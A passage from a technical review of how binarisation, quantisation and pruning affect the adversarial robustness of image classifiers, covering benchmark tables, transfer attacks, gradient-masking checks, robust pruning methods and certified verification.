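Random weights also make the gradient unreliable. Galloway and colleagues drew one layer's binary weights at random every time the network ran, so each step of an attack faced a slightly different network. One such network still had 71% accuracy after 100 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack, while nearly all the full-precision networks were at zero. Its accuracy fell to 38% after 1,000 steps. An attacker can do better by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step, so accuracy under the standard attack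 overstates the network's robustness.

### A benchmark of seven binarisation methods

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ARBiBench*, tested ResNet18 networks binarised with seven methods against ten attacks. The table shows how much of its clean accuracy each network kept under four of them. Square Attack uses the network's scores, while the Evolutionary attack sees only the predicted label:

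| Attack | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, binarised | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 7.9% | 0–4.6% | 2.5% | 5.7–26.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner, $\ell_2$ | 34.1% | 6.6–24.9% | 26.6% | 39.9–68.2% |
| Square Attack | 18.2% | 17.5–28.4% | 0.1% | 1.5–10.4% |
| Evolutionary | 37.8% | 78.5–81.7% | 49.5% | 79.1–84.0% |

One paper concludes that binarised networks are more robust than full-precision ones when the attacker has no access to gradients. On CIFAR-10, the binarised networks kept about 80% of their clean accuracy under the Evolutionary attack but less than 5% under PGD, with the same perturbation limit. Adversarial examples therefore existed for almost all the images, but the Evolutionary attack usually failed to find them within 10,000 queries. The difficulty of finding them may delay a real attacker who sees only labels, but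 it doesn't indicate a wider margin.

The ImageNet results under PGD and Carlini–Wagner are harder to dismiss, because every binarised network did better than the full-precision one. To look for the cause, Zhao and colleagues built a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With 6,000 training images per class, the full-precision network was more robust to PGD, but with fewer images the binarised one overtook it. The order also reversed when they cut both networks to an eighth of their width. Binarisation may therefore limit overfitting when data are scarce, although they didn't test this directly.

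The size of the ImageNet advantage is uncertain. The PGD limit was 0.003, less than one step in an 8-bit image, and the binarised networks' accuracy fell to zero at the more usual 0.03. Dividing by clean accuracy may also favour weaker classifiers, because the images they still classify correctly may be the easy ones with wide margins. None of the ten attacks used rescaled scores, so gradient masking could also account for part of the difference, even though Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in the ImageNet networks they tried.

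### Attacks transferred between original and compressed networks

Transfer attacks are also a practical concern. A company may publish a full-precision network and run a compressed copy on phones. An attacker can then compute adversarial examples on the public version and try them on the compressed one.

Bernhard and colleagues measured transfer between networks with different bit widths. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under iterated FGSM with a limit of 0.03. Each row is the network on which they computed the attack, and each column is the network they tested. Both weights and activations are rounded:

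| Attack computed on | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Full precision | 7% | 64% | 32% | 38% | 26% |
| 1 bit | 88% | 66% | 86% | 79% | 86% |
| 2 bits | 30% | 68% | 6% | 39% | 20% |

The 2-bit to 4-bit networks still misclassified most adversarial examples computed on the full-precision network, but direct attacks were much more effective. Against the 1-bit network, the transferred examples worked slightly better than examples computed on that network itself, which is another sign of gradient masking.

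Bernhard and colleagues suggest that attacks transferred poorly because rounding can erase the change an attack makes to an activation, and because the networks' gradients were nearly perpendicular, most clearly when one network was fully binarised.

Adversarial examples from the 1-bit network hardly affected the others, even when they worked on the 1-bit network itself. Examples made with SPSA reduced that network's accuracy to 16% but left the full-precision network at 81%. The poor transfer therefore can't be due only to masking, although iterated FGSM often failed on the 1-bit network.

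Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples computed on their binarised networks severely reduced the full-precision network's accuracy, but those computed on the full-precision network worked poorly on the binarised ones. They used SI-NI-FGSM, an attack designed to transfer. It uses momentum and combines gradients from several rescaled copies of the image, which makes it less dependent on the details of one network. On ImageNet, transfer between full-precision and binarised networks was weak in both directions, but examples transferred well from one binarised network to another.

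These experiments compare networks trained separately at each precision. A network rounded or pruned after training stays much closer to its original, so attacks should transfer better between the two. Consistent with this, Costa and Pinto, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, and Vora and colleagues found that attacks computed on the original network usually also worked on its compressed copy.

An early paper, *To compress or not to compress* (Yiren Zhao, Ilia Shumailov and others, 2018), covered pruned networks and those whose weights and activations had at least 4 bits. A survey, *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), summarises what appears to be the same work and reports that adversarial examples transferred between compressed and uncompressed networks, and between different compressed versions. According to the survey, stronger compression made transfer only marginally harder, and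 success depended heavily on the network, the compression method and the attack. This fits the pattern above, in which transfer is weakest for fully binarised networks.

### Defences that rely on poor transfer between bit widths

Combining networks with different bit widths might stop an attack if attacks made for one bit width often fail at another. Bernhard and colleagues tried this with five networks, one at full precision and four with 1 to 4 bits. On CIFAR-10, the combined system gave an answer only if at least four of the networks agreed. It answered for 87% of clean images and was right on 90% of those.

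They then attacked the full-precision network and gave the resulting images to the whole system. The system rejected or correctly classified 60% of the images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, 44% of those from iterated FGSM and 41% of those from SPSA. The attacks therefore often succeeded even though they targeted only one of the five networks. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements it.

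Such an attacker can target all the networks together, for instance by adding up their losses and following the gradient of the sum. EMPIR, a defence that Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan published in 2020, also combines networks of different precisions. They reported that it was more robust than a single full-precision network. Gupta and Ajanthan recount that Tramèr and colleagues broke EMPIR later that year with only a minor change to the attack's loss function.

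Double-Win Quant (2021) varies the precision at random when the network runs, so the attacker can't know which bit width will process an image. The transfer table gives a rough idea of how much this might help. An attack computed on the 2-bit network leaves it with 6% accuracy, the 3-bit network with 39% and the 4-bit network with 20%. A system that chose among these three networks at random would have an expected accuracy of about 22% against this attack.

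However, that figure is for an attacker who prepares for only one precision. An attacker who averages the gradients over all possible bit widths should do better, as with random weights. A fair test of a random-precision defence therefore has to include such an attack, and should also report the network's robustness at each precision. If the network is robust at every bit width, the protection doesn't depend on keeping the choice secret.

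### Checks for a credible test

Several inexpensive checks can expose masking, although a network can pass any one of them and still have narrow margins:

- Use more steps and more random starting points. If accuracy levels off well above zero while another attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. In Gupta and Ajanthan's tests, neither more steps nor a different step size brought ordinary PGD's accuracy on binarised networks down to zero.
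- Raise the perturbation limit. At a limit of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10% under a successful attack. A higher figure shows that the attack is failing. This check gave no warning for the binarised ResNet-18, perhaps because PGD's random first step moved some images to places where the gradient was usable.
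- Rescale the scores with several constants, or use a loss that doesn't depend on their scale. One such loss, which AutoAttack also uses, brought PGD's accuracy on the ResNet-18 with binary weights down from 26.98% to zero. With binary activations as well, it left 4.57%, compared with 0.03% for the best rescaled attack.
- Run more than one attack that uses no gradients. Square Attack reduced accuracy on the ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0.41%, but left 21.45% when the activations were binary too. Because ZOO can fail on rounded activations, it shouldn't be the only attack of this kind.
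- Transfer adversarial examples from the uncompressed network and, if possible, from a separately trained one. If they work better than direct attacks, the direct attacks are missing something. If they fail, the compressed network may still be vulnerable. Transferred examples left Bernhard and colleagues' 1-bit network with about 60% accuracy, but the direct Carlini–Wagner attack left 11%.

As in AutoAttack, an image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. The uncompressed network should be tested with the same attacks, with the scale of its scores adjusted separately, because gradient masking there could hide a gain from compression, as masking in the compressed copy could create a false gain.

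## Compression combined with adversarial training

Li and colleagues' robust ResNet20 lost almost all its accuracy under attack when they retrained it on ordinary images, whether they quantised it or kept it at full precision. The loss in this kind of retraining depends only on the network's scores at the images themselves, so it doesn't penalise a decision boundary that passes within 8/255 of them. Retraining will therefore move the boundary closer to some images if that helps to classify others. Adversarial retraining penalises boundaries this close because it computes the loss at altered images that an attack finds within the same distance.

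Heavy pruning can remove most of a network's ability to classify. Ye, Xu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), pruned filters from adversarially trained ResNets. Without retraining, almost all of the pruned networks dropped to 10% accuracy, which is chance level on CIFAR-10.

Most methods designed to keep a pruned network robust use adversarial training both before and after pruning. One exception in the survey by Piras and colleagues is PwoA, which retrains the pruned network to imitate the outputs of its robust dense original, without using adversarial examples. In the survey's tests, which used AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PwoA preserved much of the robustness in some cases but not others. The dense ResNet18 had 49.5% robust accuracy, and PwoA kept 45.4% at 90% sparsity but only 29.0% at 99%. On VGG16, robust accuracy fell from 45.1% to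 30.5% at 90% sparsity.

### Pruning during adversarial training

Ye and colleagues treat pruning as part of the training problem. They minimise the adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ over the weights $\theta$, on condition that $\theta$ equals a second set of weights $z$ that has the required sparsity. To solve this they use ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which lets the two sets differ at first and gradually forces them together. A third array, $u$, accumulates the difference between them. Each round has four steps:

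1. Run PGD on a batch of images to produce adversarial examples.
2. Update $\theta$ to reduce $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - z + u\|_2^2$, where $\rho$ sets the strength of the pull towards $z$.
3. Set $z$ to $\theta + u$, keep the filters with the largest norms and set the others to zero.
4. Add $\theta - z$ to $u$.

When single weights are pruned instead of filters, one weight might be 0.3 in $\theta$ and zero in $z$. The pull towards zero is proportional to 0.3 in the first round, 0.6 in the second and 0.9 in the third if the weight doesn't move. The weight soon shrinks if the adversarial loss hardly depends on it. If the loss holds it in place, its entry in $\theta + u$ grows until it ranks among the largest, and the weight then becomes nonzero in $z$. The method still selects weights by size, but adversarial training can change the sizes first.

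The method starts from an adversarially trained network and ends with fine-tuning, so Piras and colleagues class it as pruning after training, although Ye and colleagues call it concurrent.

The hardest test on CIFAR-10 reduced a ResNet18 to a sixteenth of its filters in every layer, which leaves roughly one weight in 256. The attack was ten-step PGD at 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
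|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet18 | 82.71% | 49.31% |
| Small network trained from scratch | 57.16% | 34.40% |
| Pruned after adversarial training, then retrained | 60.26% | 36.18% |
| Pruned with ADMM | 64.17% | 37.99% |

Compared with training the small network from scratch, pruning and then retraining gains 1.8 points of robust accuracy, and using ADMM gains another 1.8. Both remain well below the dense network. A starting network twice as wide as the final one was enough, rather than one sixteen times as wide. From that smaller start, ADMM reached 64.53% clean and 37.90% robust accuracy, while pruning followed by retraining reached 64.39% and 38.05%, so ADMM brought no benefit in this case.

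The comparison with training from scratch is fairer than in many pruning studies, because Ye and colleagues doubled the training time for small networks whose loss was still falling. But they chose which checkpoint to report by its loss on the test images, which biases all the accuracies somewhat upward.

The contrast between pruning and training from scratch looks much greater on MNIST. The smallest network trained from scratch gave every image the same label and had 11.35% accuracy. A network of the same size, pruned from one four times as wide, had 96.22% clean accuracy and 89.41% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Since both networks have the same structure, the one trained from scratch evidently had enough capacity, but training failed to find a good solution.

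Different initial weights could fix this without pruning. Ye and colleagues tried seven weight initialisations with three optimisers, ran each combination ten times, and concluded that the small network was extremely difficult to train from scratch. But one combination averaged 78.86% clean and 70.47% robust accuracy. If its failed runs had the usual 11.35% accuracy, at least eight of the ten runs must have succeeded. Some of pruning's apparent benefit on MNIST therefore comes from comparing it with a badly initialised baseline.

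### Learning which weights to keep

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, in *HYDRA* (2020), question the assumption that small weights matter least for robustness. Their method chooses the mask $m$ by its effect on the adversarial loss:

$$\hat m = \arg\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta \odot m) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|m\|_0 \le k,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $k$ the number to keep, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask.

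Because the pruning mask contains only zeros and ones, gradient descent can't adjust it directly. HYDRA therefore gives every weight of an adversarially trained network a continuous importance score. For 20 epochs, the weights stay fixed and only the scores change. The forward pass uses the $k$ weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, while the backward pass updates all the scores, so a pruned weight can return. HYDRA then fixes the mask and fine-tunes the surviving weights on adversarial examples for 100 epochs, starting from their values in the dense network.

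The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The dense network had 82.7% and 51.9%:

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |
| Smallest weights removed | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
| HYDRA with random initial scores | 75.0% / 44.8% | 73.3% / 42.5% | 66.1% / 36.4% |
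| Compact network trained from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, grows from 1.8 points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity to 7.6 at 99%. But this advantage depends on setting each weight's initial importance score in proportion to the weight itself. With random initial scores, HYDRA does worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity. A weight's size is evidently a good first estimate of its importance, which HYDRA then improves by learning the scores.

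Sehwag and colleagues also compared HYDRA with Ye and colleagues' method, starting from the same dense VGG16 and using the same kind of adversarial training. HYDRA's accuracy under PGD was 45.1% at 90% sparsity and 37.9% at 99%, compared with 44.4% and 34.1% for Ye and colleagues' method.

Removing weights can give some robustness to a network that had none, even when the remaining weights keep their original values. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG16 trained only on ordinary images, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD. They learned a mask that removed half its weights and did no fine-tuning. The pruned network had 43.5% accuracy under PGD. However, they used adversarial examples throughout the search for the mask, so the search was a form of adversarial training that could only switch weights on or off. The result is therefore weak evidence about pruning that ignores the attack.

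Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, take this further by starting from an untrained network. They fix each weight at +1 or −1 at random and learn only which weights to keep, training on images altered by PGD.

Weights of this size produce very large scores, which shrink the gradient as in the binarised networks described earlier. The small gradient makes the mask harder to learn. Liu and colleagues solve this by normalising the scores just before the softmax.

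They also choose how many weights to keep in each layer, keeping $m_i$ of the $n_i$ weights in layer $i$ so that $m_i/n_i^{\,p}$ is the same for every layer, with $p$ between 0 and 1. Suppose one layer has a thousand weights, another has a million, and the network may keep 1% of the total. With $p=1$, the small layer keeps only 10 weights, and losing or gaining one of them could change the output a great deal. With $p=0.5$, it keeps about 307 and the large layer still has about 9,700.

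Liu and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack. They report that these networks always outperform earlier robust binary networks and, on some datasets, are more accurate than robust full-precision networks.

### Pruning and quantisation in one problem

Gui, Wang and colleagues, in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019), combine pruning, factorisation and quantisation in a method called ATMC. It writes each weight matrix as

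$$W = UV + C,$$

and limits the total number of non-zero entries in $U$, $V$ and $C$ across all layers. It also allows each of these matrices at most $2^b$ different non-zero values, or 256 for 8 bits. Training minimises the adversarial loss under both limits.

ADMM again makes this manageable by keeping one copy of the weights sparse and the other quantised. The quantisation step sorts the weights into groups of similar values and replaces each weight with its group's average, except in one group, which stays at zero. The permitted values can therefore be unevenly spaced and adapt to the weights.

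Gui and colleagues report that ATMC stays close to the clean and robust accuracy of a dense adversarially trained network at high compression. Quantising from 32 to 8 bits made the networks about four times smaller at the same sparsity, and their robustness remained competitive. Most of the tests used seven-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

They also conclude that ordinary compression has a "hidden price" in robustness, because a network pruned and retrained on ordinary images did badly under attack. But that network never had adversarial training, so it was probably just as fragile before pruning. To show that compression removed robustness, they would have needed to start with a robust network.

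### Three comparisons

Whether a pruned network counts as more robust depends on the dense network chosen for comparison. One of Ye and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 shows this well. They halved the number of filters in every layer of a version of LeNet and compared the result with dense networks of several widths, all adversarially trained:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
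|---|---|---|
| Pruned network | 70.50% | 37.92% |
| Dense network of the same size | 65.01% | 36.30% |
| Its dense parent, twice as wide | 72.80% | 37.67% |
| Best dense network, four times as wide | 74.91% | 38.65% |

The pruned network is more robust than a dense network of the same size. An engineer with a fixed memory budget would therefore do better to train a larger network and prune it.

The pruned network's lead over its dense parent is only 0.25 percentage points, or about 25 of the 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. This is the relevant comparison for the claim that pruning widens margins, but it also needs a control for extra training.

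The best dense network beats the pruned one on both measures. In this case, someone with no memory limit who wanted the most robust classifier would have no reason to prune.

Papers with similar results can reach opposite conclusions if they emphasise different comparisons. For example, HYDRA's VGG16 at 90% sparsity is 3.9 points more robust than a compact network trained from scratch, but 2.4 points less robust than the dense network it was pruned from.

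### Robust overfitting

Even if pruning reduces a network's capacity, it may improve robustness by limiting robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked training images can keep rising during adversarial training after accuracy on attacked test images has started to fall. A sparse network has fewer weights with which to fit the peculiarities of the training examples, so it may generalise better. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), which introduced the pruning methods FlyingBird and RobustBird, links sparsity to a reduction in robust overfitting.

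Some other results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet18 on Tiny-ImageNet, removed the smallest weights across the network and retrained it adversarially. Accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 14.4% for the dense network to 15.8% at 30% sparsity, 16.1% at 60% and 17.3% at 90%. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure showed no clear trend, with accuracy of 49.4% for the dense network and 46.6%, 49.6% and 47.1% at the same three sparsities.

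Sehwag and colleagues found a similar gain on SVHN. Pruning 90% of a wide ResNet's weights raised its accuracy under PGD from 60.1% to 62.8% and its clean accuracy from 93.5% to 94.4%. At 95% sparsity, robust accuracy fell back to 59.8%. They saw such gains mainly in their larger networks, which are more likely to have spare capacity.

A simpler remedy for overfitting is to use the dense network from before its robust accuracy began to fall. If a study tests the dense parent only at the end of training, it may attribute to pruning a gain that an earlier checkpoint would have given without it. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by reporting the point at which the sum of clean and robust accuracy was highest. However, their pruned networks had an extra round of adversarial training, and they show no dense network with the same extra training.

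They also estimated how large the PGD limit had to be before the attack succeeded on each image. They call the average a lower bound on the distortion, although an attack can only give an upper bound. The averages are also too erratic to show that pruning widened the average margin. When they pruned the same share of every layer in the CIFAR-10 network, the average rose from 2.52 to 3.22 at 30% sparsity and fell to 1.53 at 90%, while robust accuracy changed by less than three points.

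Wang and colleagues' own training method, inverse weights inheritance, reverses the usual order by copying the weights of a small pruned network into a large one, then continuing adversarial training there. They report that the large network becomes more robust than one trained from scratch. Because the final network is large, any benefit would have to come from a better starting point rather than from having fewer weights. A fair baseline would need as much total training as the small and large networks received together.

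### Re-evaluation with AutoAttack

Most of these results rely on PGD, which can overstate robustness. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023), in *Samples on Thin Ice*, re-tested networks pruned with ATMC, Ye and colleagues' method and HYDRA. They used an extended version of AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each cell below gives the originally reported robust accuracy, or the figure produced by the method's own code, followed by the new one:

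| Method and network | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 43.8% → 38.2% | 43.2% → 36.3% |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 41.8% → 36.9% | 42.8% → 35.7% |
| Ye and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 43.4% → 44.1% | 44.2% → 43.0% |
| Ye and colleagues, VGG-16 | 43.6% → 40.5% | 44.0% → 38.2% |
| HYDRA, wide ResNet | 55.2% → 52.8% | 54.2% → 50.9% |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 49.5% → 46.7% | 48.7% → 45.1% |

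The new figures are 3.8 points lower on average. The one increase, of 0.7 points, is small enough to be sampling noise, since the test used only 1,000 images.

The weaker attacks also understated the loss of robustness from pruning. In the original figures, raising sparsity from 90% to 95% made almost no difference to robustness on average. Under AutoAttack, the same increase made all six networks less robust, by an average of 1.7 points. A fair comparison has to test the dense parent with AutoAttack as well.

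In a later survey, Piras and colleagues identified 26 methods designed to produce pruned and robust networks. Only nine had published AutoAttack results, though some of the others predate AutoAttack. For their benchmark, they ran the available code on two architectures, two datasets and several sparsities, then tested every network with AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than the PGD figures in the original papers. Part of that gap may come from retraining the networks, and some of the sparsities didn't match exactly.

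The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 after the removal of single weights. The survey gives dense parents only for methods that prune after training:

| Method | Dense parent | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
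| RobustBird | – | 43.4% | 44.6% | 37.1% |
| TwinRep | – | 42.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% |
| MAD | 43.5% | 41.1% | 39.0% | 29.3% |

HARP and FlyingBird resist attacks best. HARP learns how many weights to remove from each layer as well as which ones. FlyingBird prunes during adversarial training and regularly restores some of the removed weights, choosing those with the largest gradients. Both can leave sensitive layers denser than the rest, and Piras and colleagues suspect this is why the two methods do best.

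They tested the idea with a much simpler method that removes the smallest weights. LAMP, a rule that sets a different sparsity for each layer and needs little computation, raised ResNet18's robust accuracy at 99% sparsity from 30.0% to 37.0%. That is higher than with TwinRep or MAD, and almost as high as with Ye and colleagues' method. Few papers that propose complicated ways of choosing weights compare them with such a simple alternative.

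HYDRA's results are lower in the benchmark than in its own paper, partly because the original networks used extra training images, which the benchmark left out to make the comparison fair.

Every pruned ResNet18 with a listed parent is less robust than that parent. The same is true of the VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10, except for HYDRA at 90% sparsity, which reaches 43.8% against its parent's 42.8%. No pruned network in the CIFAR-10 benchmark is more robust than the best dense network of the same architecture, although FlyingBird comes within 0.6 points on VGG16. HARP lost robustness but gained clean accuracy, from 81.3% to 83.4% at 90% sparsity, so its fine-tuning may have traded one for the other.

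The results on SVHN are more favourable. HARP's dense ResNet18 had 42.1% robust accuracy, which rose to 46.8% after HARP removed 75% of the structures, and clean accuracy rose too. This is the benchmark's best evidence that a pruned network can be more robust than its dense original under a strong attack. But the dense original was not especially robust, since HYDRA's dense ResNet18 reached 44.7% on the same data, and no dense network was given HARP's additional training for comparison. Piras and colleagues use SVHN only to check their CIFAR-10 conclusions, because they had to adapt several methods to it and some networks failed to train.

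The ranking also changes with the size of the perturbation. Piras and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against the perturbation limit for three methods on CIFAR-10, using HO-FMN, a tuned minimum-norm attack. HARP was the most robust to small perturbations, FlyingBird usually led in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA led for larger ones. A method can therefore have more images with margins just above 8/255 but fewer with very wide margins, and this difference isn't visible from accuracy at the standard limit alone.

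The benchmark dates from 2024, and later results can't always be compared directly with its figures. In 2025, Feng and colleagues reported 54.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 90% sparsity, which is higher than any CIFAR-10 figure in the table, but they used a wide ResNet rather than the ResNet18 used here.

### Which images change after pruning

*Samples on Thin Ice* also examines which images a robust network gets wrong after pruning. Piras and colleagues used a minimum-norm attack to estimate each test image's distance from the dense network's decision boundary, then looked for unaltered images that the dense and pruned networks classified differently.

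Pruning caused each of the twelve networks to misclassify some images that its dense version had classified correctly. These images made up 3.2% to 6.0% of the test set and were usually close to the dense network's decision boundary. When one of them was paired at random with an image that the pruned network still classified correctly, the misclassified image was closer to the boundary in 89% to 96% of cases, depending on the network.

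Pruning also corrected the classification of between 1.1% and 5.0% of all test images. These images tended to be closer to the boundary than those both networks got wrong, though this pattern was weaker. In Ye and colleagues' ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, corrections outnumbered new errors, 5.0% to 3.7%. As with Kiseleva's rounded networks, the boundary moved in both directions, and images near it were the most likely to change sides.

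These are changes in clean accuracy, so they don't show which images lose their robustness. An image whose margin shrinks from 9/255 to 7/255 is still classified correctly but no longer counts as robust at 8/255. To find such images, one would have to measure each image's margin again on the pruned network and compare it with the original.

For future work, Piras and colleagues suggest using the original distances to give some images more weight during training, which might help the pruned network keep images it would otherwise lose.

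## Guaranteed margins: pruning and formal verification

An adversarial example may still exist even when every attack in AutoAttack fails on an image. A formal verifier instead tries to prove that no change within the limit alters the predicted class. A successful proof at 8/255 guarantees an input margin of at least 8/255. Gradient masking can't inflate this result, because the proof doesn't depend on an attack failing.

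Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier completes such a proof. It gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, just as an attack gives an upper one:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Verifiers often fail to certify robust inputs because their bounds are too loose or they run out of time. Certified accuracy can therefore rise after pruning either because the margins grew or because the same margins became easier to prove.

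### Interval bounds and unstable ReLUs

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and can move by up to $r$ in either direction, the values that the layer passes to its ReLUs have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

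A ReLU is unstable if its input can change sign within the allowed perturbation. A stable ReLU is easy to analyse because, within that range, it either always passes its input on or always outputs zero. An exact verifier may have to consider both cases for every unstable ReLU, and twenty unstable ReLUs give about a million combinations.

Removing a small weight can make a ReLU stable. Suppose a neuron computes $x_1 + 0.2x_2 - 0.89$ before its ReLU, and an attacker can change each coordinate of the input $(1, 0)$ by up to 0.1. The interval of possible values has midpoint 0.11 and radius $0.1 \times (1 + 0.2) = 0.12$, so it runs from −0.01 to 0.23 and the ReLU is unstable. Without the weight of 0.2, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.21 and the ReLU is always active.

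Pruning narrows this neuron's interval at every input, but it can also move the midpoint. At $(0.95, 1)$, the interval changes from $[0.14, 0.38]$ to $[-0.04, 0.16]$, so a stable ReLU becomes unstable.

Interval bounds become loose over several layers because they don't account for neurons sharing inputs. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, $x+2$ and $-x+2$. Their sum is always 4, but adding their separate intervals, 2–3 and 1–2, gives a bound of 3–5.

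Pruning the weight of −1 makes the second neuron always output 2. The network's output, which was constant, becomes $x+4$. The network is now more sensitive to its input, yet its bound narrows to 4–5.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) found that interval bounds can be far too loose even for purely linear networks. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) tested a deep, narrow network in which the intervals widened exponentially with depth, and found that pruning suppressed this growth. Some of that reduction may come from less overestimation by the interval method itself.

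### Sparse weights and faster proofs

Xiao and colleagues wanted to speed up exact verification. They adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and made it progressively simpler. First they added an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and then they set weights smaller than 0.001 to zero. Finally, they replaced ReLUs that were active on fewer than 10% of training images with zero, and those that were inactive on fewer than 10% with the identity. The table gives results for a limit of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

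| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| With $\ell_1$ penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| With small weights removed as well | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| With ReLUs replaced as well | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6 s |

The verifier had an hour per image for the first network, which was tested on only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the others. Removing the small weights raised certified accuracy by seven points and hardly changed clean accuracy. Weights this small probably have little effect on the margins, so most of the gain must come from the verifier finishing more proofs in time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which introduced this verifier, suggests that zero weights speed it up by making the optimisation problem smaller and by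 avoiding numerical trouble from coefficients of very different sizes.

Xiao and colleagues then added a penalty on unstable ReLUs. For a ReLU whose input has lower bound $l$ and upper bound $u$, the penalty is

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u),$$

which is high when the bounds have opposite signs. The next table compares networks without and with this penalty. All of them had the earlier simplifications:

| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
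|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 95.12% → 95.13% | 91.58% → 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 91.64% → 92.05% | 77.99% → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 51.58% → 49.92% | 45.53% → 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 31.28% → 26.78% | 7.09% → 20.27% |

The penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 31.28% to 26.78%. Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD, so it could have risen or fallen. Xiao and colleagues attribute the certified gain mainly to faster verification.

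By contrast, a larger network trained with the penalty had 93.25% accuracy under PGD on MNIST at 0.3, slightly more than the smaller network, but only 59.60% certified accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that adversarial training alone, under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, favours sparse weights. In a linear classifier, the attacker can shift the score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Training against the attacker therefore pushes the $\ell_1$ norm down, much as an $\ell_1$ penalty does, and such penalties tend to drive weights to zero. Xiao and colleagues also saw many sparse layers in adversarially trained nonlinear networks. If robust training produces sparsity, the sparsity of robust networks doesn't show that pruning makes networks robust. The sparsity from adversarial training was too weak to make proofs practical, since the network trained this way alone reached only 19% certified accuracy.

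### Wider margins or easier proofs

In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) report that it can. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network and pruned it in sixteen rounds. In each round of unstructured pruning, they removed a fifth of the remaining convolutional weights, reset the rest to their initial values and repeated the full training schedule. Each pruned network's final training run was therefore as long as the dense network's.

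Some networks had adversarial training and others had certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst possible loss. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The verifier, β-CROWN, had up to 300 seconds per image:

| Training | Pruning | Share kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | None | 100% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
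| Adversarial | Smallest weights | 3% of weights | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |
| Adversarial | Channels | 35% of channels | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% |
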